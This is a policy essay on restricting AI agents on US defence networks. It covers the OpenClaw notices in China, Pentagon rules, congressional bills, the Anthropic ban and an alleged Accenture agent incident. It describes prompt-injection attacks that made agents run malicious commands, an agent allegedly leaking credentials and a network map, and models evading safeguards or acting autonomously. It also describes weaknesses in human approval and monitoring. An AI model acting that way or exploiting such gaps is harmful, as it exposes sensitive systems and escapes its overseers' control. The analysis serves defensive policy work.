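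Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the notices, so the details are less certain than those of a published regulation. Saying that China banned OpenClaw would overstate the restrictions, because the notices varied and private companies and individuals could still use it.

The official reasons are better documented, because China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published a warning that month. CNCERT said OpenClaw needed extensive permissions to work on its own, including access to local files and the ability to install extensions, while its default security settings were weak. It listed four dangers: hidden instructions in web pages, mistaken deletion of important data, malicious skills, and vulnerabilities in the program itself. Researchers outside China had documented all four, so the warning need not have been only a pretext for controlling foreign software.

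Local governments were encouraging the same technology at the time. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposed subsidies and other support for businesses building on OpenClaw, and a high-tech district in Wuxi drew up similar plans. This support is partly compatible with the restrictions, because a start-up can try an agent on its own data and bear much of the loss if it goes wrong, whereas a state bank would risk its customers' records. Local officials were also competing for investment, which gave them a reason to be more enthusiastic than the security agencies.

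A rule against a named program is quick to issue and fairly easy to enforce, since an IT department can search its computers for it, but the rule can become outdated quickly. A notice that names only OpenClaw does not cover Nanobot or a company's own agent, even if both have the same access to files and email. If a later version of OpenClaw were much safer, the notice would still apply to it.

Requiring prior approval is better suited to agents, provided the approving office examines the program's permissions as well as its name. An OpenClaw agent confined to a folder of public documents is much less dangerous than a different, approved agent with an administrator's password.

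### The Pentagon's rules on AI and software

US defence law has concentrated on protecting AI systems from attackers. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI it obtains from contractors, and to include that framework in its contracts. The framework must address insider threats, supply chain weaknesses, tampering and theft.

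These protections matter to anyone who uses an agent, because an attacker who alters a model before delivery can affect every office that installs it. But a contractor could meet strict standards for protecting its model and still deliver an agent that deletes the wrong files. Section 1513 mainly keeps outsiders away from the model and does little to limit which systems the model can reach.

The Pentagon's newer procedures come closer to everyday use. The DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War, took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, notes that it encourages staff to use AI to write software faster while reflecting officials' concern about leaks. Its main requirements for AI are these:

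- Staff may not put non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's own systems and has approval.
- A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI generates or modifies, and must test it as thoroughly as code written by people.
- Suppliers of approved AI services for the department's own software must guarantee by contract that they will not use government data or prompts to train outside models.
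- Each part of the department must set performance benchmarks for an AI capability, check them before deployment, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

The instruction's AI section does not mention agents, including personal assistants such as OpenClaw, but its general rules would still prohibit most unofficial uses of them. Suppose a logistics officer installs OpenClaw on a work laptop, connects it to a commercial model over the internet and asks it to summarise supply records. Even if the agent made no mistakes, the officer would have broken the rule on data, because the records are not public and the model is neither approved nor on the department's systems.

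The DoW also requires its offices to link their software inventories to tools that detect and deal with unauthorised programs. Anyone who wants to build an open-source component into a military system has to examine who controls the project, and distinguish established foundations from individuals or "small, unaudited groups". OpenClaw would be hard to review in this way because it is a young project whose code and extensions change quickly.

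An approved agent that runs on the department's own network can satisfy the rule on data while having far more access than it needs. The requirement for human review covers AI-generated changes to critical functions, so it would apply if the agent rewrote a firewall's code. It probably would not apply if the agent emptied a shared folder or sent a document to the wrong office, since neither involves changing software. The department's general cybersecurity rules, which include least privilege, still cover the agent's account, but an administrator has to apply them, and the agent can work through thousands of files in minutes.

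Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a Pentagon playbook, advises developers to keep AI-generated outputs away from classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI) until they have validated the safeguards for that type of data. Teams must also account for the rules of the system where their software will run. The Pentagon ranks cloud systems by impact level. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, while level 5 handles CUI. If a team develops software at level 2 for deployment at level 5, the stricter level 5 rules apply to what it produces.

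Offices can request exceptions to the instruction, and the waiver board created by Hegseth's strategy can probably set it aside, because it is not a statute. Only Congress can repeal section 1513.

### Reporting duties in Congress

Most of the newer proposals in Congress would require incident reporting. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, released in May 2026, would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. MeriTalk reports that the same draft calls for a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of AI models on the department's platforms. The two measures are compatible if the department uses the incident reports to slow or stop deployments. Otherwise, it will deploy more agents sooner and only keep better records of the damage they cause.

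By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. The reporting programme was in the May draft, and it will bind the Pentagon only if it stays in the final text and becomes law.

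A separate Senate bill is more demanding. In October, Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations, under which the companies would have to:

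- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material
- disclose past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without being prompted
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

The third duty would close a gap by requiring companies to report unprompted autonomous actions as well as break-ins. They would have to report a case like OpenAI's German wiki episode even if they classed it as misalignment.

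The deadlines would also be much shorter than OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare break-in. But the seven-day period begins only when a company discovers that an issue is material, so a company that reaches that conclusion slowly has longer to report. The deadline also would not make companies discover issues sooner, and late discovery was the problem in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations.

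The reports would go to the Pentagon, which might not pass them on to the owner of an affected website. Companies below the $100 million threshold would not have to report, though a small contractor can just as easily give an agent an administrator's password.

Senator Gillibrand had already proposed the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines in June, as part of a broader bill. Her office's announcement, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026), lists a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or select their targets, and a ban on autonomous weapons with some exceptions. The bill would also require written approval from an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before the military deploys "high-consequence" AI, including systems for cyber operations. Depending on the final definitions, that could cover the Army's network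 agents. Unlike a reporting duty, this requirement could stop a dangerous deployment before it caused harm, although a busy senior official might approve whatever the staff recommend.

A weaker alternative is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Texas congressman Jackson offered to the House defence bill. It would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to help AI contractors reduce espionage and insider threats.

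The separate bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The usual way to avoid this is to attach a proposal to the defence act, but other proposals are competing for a place in it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push in November to add stricter export controls on AI chips to the same act. They also report that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, which should improve Gillibrand's chances if she has to reintroduce her bills.

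### Why the ban on Anthropic is different

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, the best-known US restriction on an AI company, arose from a disagreement over what the military could use Claude for, not from a judgement that AI agents are unsafe. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

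On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally notified the company in early March. Such designations are mainly meant for suppliers through which an adversary could spy on or sabotage government systems. This one restricts both the department's own use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their Pentagon work.

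The government's security argument in court was that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. An army can reasonably worry about depending on a supplier. But this concern is about Anthropic's control over Claude, and has little to do with how much control an agent has over the Pentagon's files and networks. It would apply equally to a chatbot with no access to any system.

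The exemptions also suggest that officials had not found Claude too unreliable to use. In a memo of 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. She allowed exemptions for mission-critical work that directly supports national security operations and has no viable alternative, as long as the office submits a plan to reduce the risk. If officials had found Claude too unreliable, they would have had the most reason to stop using it for critical work.

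Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation under one of the laws, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Neither decision settled whether the designation was lawful. In October, Vincent described the dispute as ongoing and relations between the two sides as "sharply fractured".

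The Pentagon has turned to other suppliers. In May, eight companies signed agreements for its classified networks, and Anthropic was not among them. Whether the change makes those networks safer depends on the replacement models and the access they receive, but the ban doesn't regulate a model's resistance to attack or its access. Anthropic's own tests found GPT-5.6 Sol much less resistant to prompt injection than Claude Opus 5, and this resistance matters more for an agent than for a chatbot.

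## The case for restricting agents on defence networks, premise by premise

On 29 October 2026 WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that a contractor for the consulting company Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a sensitive system on the Pentagon's NIPRNet. Accenture rejects the allegations, and nobody has publicly proved them. The alleged incident is a useful test of the case for stricter rules because it involves an unapproved agent with an administrator's access.

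### The alleged incident

According to WIRED's sources, the contractor wanted the agent to write code and set up cloud servers, and gave it their own login. The login had administrative access and let the agent bypass the normal login controls. The agent could then save code to a production environment, a live system that several intelligence agencies use and that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI). It allegedly kept this access for two months before anyone identified and fixed the problem.

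The agent also needed the internet for its work, and it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website that WIRED did not name. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports that the US standards institute, NIST, had flagged the site as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case.

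All the published details come from WIRED's sources. Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, says her outlet had not verified them. TechRadar's *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* describes the credential leak as confirmed, but the other accounts say only that it appears to have happened.

Accenture told WIRED that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who had investigated, or whether it was denying that the contractor connected the agent, that the agent sent out data, or both. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems.

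WIRED's sources say Accenture should have reported the incident within 72 hours and at first did not report it. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a standard defence contract clause, sets that deadline, which runs from when the contractor discovers an incident. The clause defines an incident broadly enough to include an accidental disclosure, but it mainly covers unclassified systems owned by a contractor, or operated by or for one. A system that belongs to the Pentagon might fall outside it, although other reporting rules could still apply. Nobody has publicly established whether Accenture had a duty to report under this clause.

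It is also unclear whether the two months of alleged connection fell before the Pentagon's ban on Claude, after it or across it. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* dates the incident only to earlier in 2026. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* dates Hegseth's formal decision to 3 March, four days after he and the president announced the ban. The ban has survived in court so far. A California court set aside one of the two designations on 27 August, but a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September.

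Even if WIRED's account is accurate, the cause of the alleged leak is unknown. The agent might have sent the passwords by mistake or followed a hostile instruction, or somebody might have set it up to use that website. In each case, the trouble would have started when someone gave a powerful login to a program the Pentagon had not approved.

### The argument for restriction

The case for keeping agents off defence networks, or confining them there, has five premises.

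1. The compromise of a defence network does grave harm, even if the network is unclassified.
2. To be useful there, an agent needs credentials and has to read material that other people wrote.
3. Nobody can yet show that its failure rate is low enough.
4. The safeguards around it leave too much harm possible.
5. Restricting it costs less than the harm the restriction prevents.

Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute draw the strictest conclusion, advising organisations not to use agents at all in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. To support this, they attacked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI while the agents checked outside code for security problems, a use their makers advertise. Instructions planted in the code led the agent to run malicious commands on the user's machine despite existing safety measures. This shows that such an attack can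 work, but not how often it would.

Michael Aaron Cody, an independent writer on defence, is more worried about how people behave. In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, he argues that convenient AI tools gradually wear down security habits. He writes mostly about chat tools and does not call for a ban, but his argument may apply more strongly to agents that can fetch files by themselves, because they are even more convenient.

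### Premise 1: compromise does grave harm

A breach of the top-secret JWICS network would clearly be grave. NIPRNet is a harder case because it is not supposed to hold classified information.

Suppose an air base's shared drive contains a hotel booking for 40 mechanics, a large order for jet fuel, a contract to repair a disused runway by 12 March, and a notice cancelling leave that week. None of the four documents is secret, but together they suggest that a squadron is about to arrive, and when.

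US classification rules account for this. Under the NASA regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Compilation*, a collection of unclassified items may be classified if it reveals a connection that needs protection and that the items do not reveal separately. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Navy told its classification officials to consider this problem because of the volume of data on its networks. The Pentagon has also known for some time that language models could make the problem worse. At a defence conference in February 2024, an audience member asked Xavier Lugo, who led the department's task force on generative AI, about models that combine unclassified data and unintentionally reveal something classified. According to DefenseScoop (2024), Lugo remarked on how popular the question was.

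The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of documents. A set of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 documents make 4,950 pairs and 10,000 make about 50 million. Nearly all these pairs reveal nothing. A clerk could never search them for the few that do, but an agent can search a large share of the drive in an afternoon.

This helps a thief who takes control of the agent, but it can also cause trouble when everything works as intended and nobody has broken in. If an officer asks an approved agent to summarise the month's activity at the base, the summary may contain a fact that ought to be classified, and the harness will save it on an unclassified network.

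A guide to classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists argues that officials should deal with this earlier, by classifying the individual items that reveal the secret. That works if one or two documents carry most of the information, but it would not work at the air base, where every document is ordinary and the staff could not run the base if each fuel order were secret.

Harm can also spread from NIPRNet to the classified networks through software. WIRED noted that the military often tests tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet or JWICS. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told the magazine that code could behave normally on the unclassified network and then do something malicious on a classified one. For that to happen, an agent would have to save bad code, reviewers would have to miss it, and somebody would have to transfer it. On a network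 with no route to the internet, the code could not easily send secrets out, but it could still delete or alter files. WIRED found no indication that hackers had reached a classified system in the alleged incident.

Matt Triner, who runs the consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that a leaked network map could help an attacker find the most important systems. If a working administrator password leaked as well, the attacker might not need to break in.

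The premise is therefore sound for a live system that intelligence agencies share, especially when the agent has administrative access, but much weaker for a folder of award nominations, even if both are on the same network.

### Premise 2: a useful agent needs credentials and reads what others wrote

Agents that defend networks encounter more hostile text than most office assistants because they have to examine attacks. The R Street Institute, a think tank, describes Microsoft's Security Copilot, which sorts alerts about phishing emails. A real phishing email is written to deceive whoever reads it.

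However, reading hostile text does not require powerful credentials. The access an agent needs depends on its task.

| Defensive task | Access it needs | Harm an attacker could still cause through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reported emails | Read those emails and label them | Get a real attack marked as harmless |
| Checking security settings | Read the settings | Keep a weakness out of the agent's report |
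| Reviewing outside code | Read the code inside a disposable sandbox | Get a malicious program approved |
| Writing and deploying code | Change live software and create servers | Install a hidden way into the network |

The alleged Accenture incident belongs in the last row. The other tasks need far less access and are closer to the confined role that Lauren Kahn, speaking to Scientific American, described for Claude on classified networks.

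Khlaaf and Milanov would still object to the first three. They advise against any agent that reads untrusted data if people use its output to make security decisions, as they would when relying on a false "harmless" label. They accept that reducing an agent's autonomy reduces the attack surface, but think it cannot fully solve a problem that comes from the model's design.

A false label can be dangerous, particularly if analysts stop opening the emails the agent has cleared. But analysts and conventional filters also let attacks through, so a rule against every tool that an attacker might fool would leave the office with no tools. The office could instead let the agent move suspicious emails up the queue but not remove any. An attacker who fooled the agent would then delay an analyst's check instead of preventing it. The premise holds for agents that change live systems, but only partly for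 agents with narrow jobs.

### Premise 3: nobody can bound the failure rate

The evidence for this premise is good. Attack success rates have fallen sharply, but they are measured on fixed collections of attacks, and ordinary error rates below about one in a hundred are hard to measure. In an AI Now Institute announcement, Khlaaf says that military AI fails to meet even basic safety thresholds. The institute contrasts military AI with the reliability standards long applied to nuclear systems.

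Defenders of agents can reply that nobody can bound the failure rate of people either. The Pentagon's record with human access is poor.

- ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* revealed in July 2025 that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems. Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervised them, but many knew too little about software to judge the work.
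- The Hacker News covered a cache of about 28 gigabytes of exposed documents that included login details for code repositories and for a highly protected Pentagon system.
- Cody points out that military enthusiasts have repeatedly posted restricted material on the forums of the video game War Thunder to win arguments about weapons.
- In October 2026, according to Reuters, the FBI removed a contractor after a failure to install a security patch exposed sensitive information on thousands of its employees.

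These cases show that it is unreasonable to require perfection from agents, but they do not show that agents are as reliable as people. They do not give a failure rate for people, because they leave out everyone who had similar access and caused no trouble. The military can also vet people, revoke their clearances and prosecute them. These measures do not stop every leak, but they give people a reason to be careful, which a program does not have.

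The comparison also depends on whether the agent replaces a person's access or adds to it. Suppose an administrator has a 1% chance of leaking a password in a given year, and an agent using the same password has an independent 1% chance. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 2% (1 − 0.99²), so adding an agent as reliable as the administrator roughly doubles the office's risk. To keep the risk where it was, the office would have to take the password away from the administrator, which it is unlikely to do.

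In the alleged incident, the contractor kept the login and also gave it to the agent. Human error was part of the problem, so it is a poor reason to accept the agent's errors as well.

### Premise 4: safeguards leave too much harm possible

An organisation can limit the damage from each agent failure even if nobody can establish a maximum failure rate. Critics doubt that these limits are good enough, and whether they are right depends on the safeguard.

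Human supervision is the weakest of them. Khlaaf and Milanov argue that developers under time pressure tend to approve an agent's requests without real thought. The digital escorts had a similar problem for a different reason. One told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers' work was not malicious, "but we really can't tell". An officer who cannot read code would be in the same position when approving an agent's changes.

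Monitoring is also weak when an agent uses an employee's account, because its actions look like the employee's. If the alleged Accenture connection did last two months, this could be part of the reason.

Air gaps are a stronger safeguard. The kind of leak alleged on NIPRNet could not happen in the same way on SIPRNet or JWICS, but an agent there could still make mistakes or follow hostile text in an imported document.

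Systems behind such barriers may also have more weaknesses than their isolation suggests. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test with intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) reports a stronger claim by Senator Mark Warner, who said at a hearing that month that the model had got into nearly all the government's classified systems within hours. Warner was repeating what he said he had heard from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency, so the official's more cautious account is safer to rely on. Identifying a vulnerability also does not show that the model could exploit it in a defended system.

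Supporters and opponents of agents can both cite this test. It suggests that a hijacked agent inside a classified network might find ways to widen its access, but the government learned about the weaknesses by letting an AI model look for them.

On balance, the premise is convincing for agents with broad access, where the main remaining safeguard is a person who approves actions, but not for an agent that can only read one folder on a network with no route out.

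### Premise 5: restriction costs less than the harm it prevents

A restriction is worth having if the size of a harm, multiplied by how much the restriction lowers its probability, is greater than the restriction's cost. Suppose an agent saves an office $1 million a year in staff time but, with administrator access, could cause a $200 million breach. Banning it saves money if the ban lowers the yearly chance of such a breach by more than half a percentage point. With narrow access, the worst damage the agent could do might cost $500,000, and a ban would lose money even if that damage occurred every year.

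The calculation changes again if the agent protects the network. Suppose it adds one percentage point to the chance of a breach through its own failures, but removes two by finding weaknesses before an attacker does. Banning it would then make the network less safe, though for a real network both figures are guesses.

Many officials and analysts believe the protective effect is large. In *Not Science Fiction*, Julia Nesheiwat, a former homeland security adviser to the president, and Courtney Manning, who directs a project called AI Imperative 2030, call AI agents for cyber defence an urgent national need. They write that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack networks in 30 countries at the same time, and that a person stepped in only once. This overstates a real case. The attack, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, hit about 30 organisations, and agents automated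 roughly 80 to 90% of the operation. The attack was still fast enough to worry a team of human analysts.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, makes a similar case about patching. He told Defense One (2026) that the government must use models like Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in public and private systems before adversaries gain the same ability. He expects tools that do this without human oversight to become more common. His argument is more persuasive because the Pentagon was still using Mythos while it was trying to remove Anthropic from its supply chain.

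Contractors that sell AI services also favour faster adoption. A sponsored post in Breaking Defense (2026), featuring the AI chief of Accenture's federal business, warns that agents give both friendly forces and adversaries a powerful toolkit for rapid cyber operations. Accenture has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although the warning about adversaries is widely shared.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the arguments for each side without trying to settle the matter. Ordinary defences still seem to help. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. The same model struggled against a hardened environment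 with active defenders. Later models may do better, but the result suggests that a well-maintained network can slow an AI attacker without an agent in charge of it.

The need for speed also justifies less access than those who cite it sometimes imply. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for AI to be "deeply embedded" in cyber defences, yet in its plan models find weaknesses and technical experts develop and deploy the patches, often with the models' help. An agent can look for weaknesses in a copy of the code without a password to the live system. During an attack, it might need authority to disconnect one infected computer within seconds, a step staff can quickly reverse. Neither job requires a general coding agent with an administrator's login and an open internet connection.

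### Staff who go around the rules

Opponents of strict rules warn that a ban may push staff towards personal accounts, where nobody can monitor them. The Pentagon has created some of the conditions for this. It pressed staff to use AI when it launched GenAI.mil, and a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said the technology had been "shoved into our face". DefenseScoop reported that people with little experience of language models were using AI without clear guidance.

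The approved tools also disappointed some users. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* cites complaints that earlier systems were more advanced. One defence official thought the military's older chatbot, NIPRGPT, could do more than early versions of GenAI.mil. About 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT. Someone who is used to a better tool and subscribes to one at home may be tempted to use it at work.

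Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff can now use approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok as well as Google's Gemini. They therefore have much less excuse for pasting a work document into a personal chatbot. But these tools might not have satisfied the contractor in the alleged incident, who reportedly wanted an agent that could write code and create servers, which a chat window cannot do.

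Nobody knows how many Pentagon staff use unapproved agents, so the warning about personal accounts rests mainly on common sense and a few complaints. The alleged incident is weak evidence for the warning. If the contractor connected the agent before the ban on Claude, the ban cannot have been the reason. If they connected it afterwards, they ignored the ban, but they might have done that whatever alternatives were approved.

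The warning supports providing good approved tools more than it supports permitting personal ones. When someone uses a personal account, the Pentagon has no contract covering the data and little chance of seeing what the agent did. Banning such accounts still makes sense even if some people disobey, as long as the department also makes disobeying difficult and provides a tool that does the job. Penalties need care too, because they can affect whether people report breaches. Triner told WIRED that an incident like the alleged one would certainly need reporting, but that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. Harsh punishment for honest reports would increase that fear.

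### Four forms of restriction

The five premises support different restrictions depending on an agent's access and the network it runs on.

| Restriction | Would it have prevented the alleged incident? | Main cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban on agents | Only if the Pentagon enforced it better than its existing rules | They lose agents that sort alerts and find weaknesses |
| Ban on unapproved and personal agents | Yes, if the network blocked the connection or staff could not share logins | Small, provided the approved tools are good enough |
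| Approved agents with narrow identities | Not by itself, because the contractor allegedly shared their own login | Time spent setting up accounts, and tasks that stop for lack of permission |
| Limits on actions by network | It could have stopped the upload and perhaps the changes to live code | Slower work, and less access to current information from the internet |

#### A total ban

A total ban has the advantage of simplicity. Officials do not have to judge each agent's access, and administrators can treat any agent they find as a violation. The Washington appeals court accepted similar reasoning about Claude when it upheld Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" and avoid a slow, expensive review of each system that used the model.

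But a total ban would add little in a case like the alleged one. Connecting a personal account to a system full of CUI probably broke existing rules whenever it happened, so another prohibition would have helped only if it came with better enforcement. The ban would also stop the Army's network agents and end searches for weaknesses like the one done with Mythos, at least on live networks. It might not stay simple either, because suppliers increasingly build AI into other products. The National Law Review describes contractors' uncertainty over whether the ban on Anthropic covers Claude inside a third-party tool that the whole company uses. A ban on agents would raise the same problem for every supplier.

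#### A ban on unapproved and personal agents

This ban directly targets the alleged conduct, and written rules already cover much of it. Whether it works depends on technical enforcement. A coding agent such as Claude Code has to reach its maker's servers to get the model's output, so the Pentagon could block sensitive systems from connecting to those servers. It could also require a physical card and a fresh confirmation for administrative work, which would make it hard to give a program someone's login. Either measure might have stopped the alleged connection on the first day.

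The ban barely hinders defenders if they can get a suitable approved agent quickly. If approval takes a year, they will either work without one or break the rule. The ban also leaves a large risk in place, because an approved agent with an administrator's password may be just as dangerous as a personal one.

#### Approved agents with narrow identities

Giving an agent a narrow identity limits the damage if its password is stolen. Suppose an approved coding agent has its own account, which can propose changes to one project, cannot create other accounts and expires every evening. If the agent sent its password to a hostile website, a thief could tamper only with proposals for that project, and only until that evening.

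None of these limits would have stopped a contractor from giving a personal login to a different agent. Applying the same limits to people would help indirectly, because a contractor who held administrative rights only for the hour they were needed would have had much less access to give away.

Most of the burden is setting up and maintaining the accounts, and some tasks will stop halfway because they need a permission nobody foresaw. For routine work, an occasional stalled task is worth accepting to avoid a stolen administrator's password.

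#### Limits on actions by network

The Pentagon already approves AI tools according to the sensitivity of the data they handle. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that an official, asked whether staff could use the new tools for activities such as targeting, replied that the tools were certified for controlled unclassified information (CUI) but did not address those activities. This kind of approval determines what information staff may put into a tool, but not what actions the tool may take.

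Limiting what agents can do would settle both. On NIPRNet, the department might let agents draft code but not deploy it, and let them connect only to approved addresses. On SIPRNet, it might let them read and summarise documents, and require independent review of any agent-written software before it moves there from NIPRNet. If the network itself had enforced these rules, the alleged upload should have failed even with the contractor's login, provided the outside website was not on the approved list.

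These limits would hamper defenders most during an attack, when an agent might need to act at once or look up a threat that appeared online that morning. The department could write exceptions in advance for a few reversible actions, such as disconnecting a single computer. It also could not set limits by network alone, because NIPRNet carries both award nominations and systems that intelligence agencies share. The same limits would be too strict for the nominations or too loose for the shared systems.
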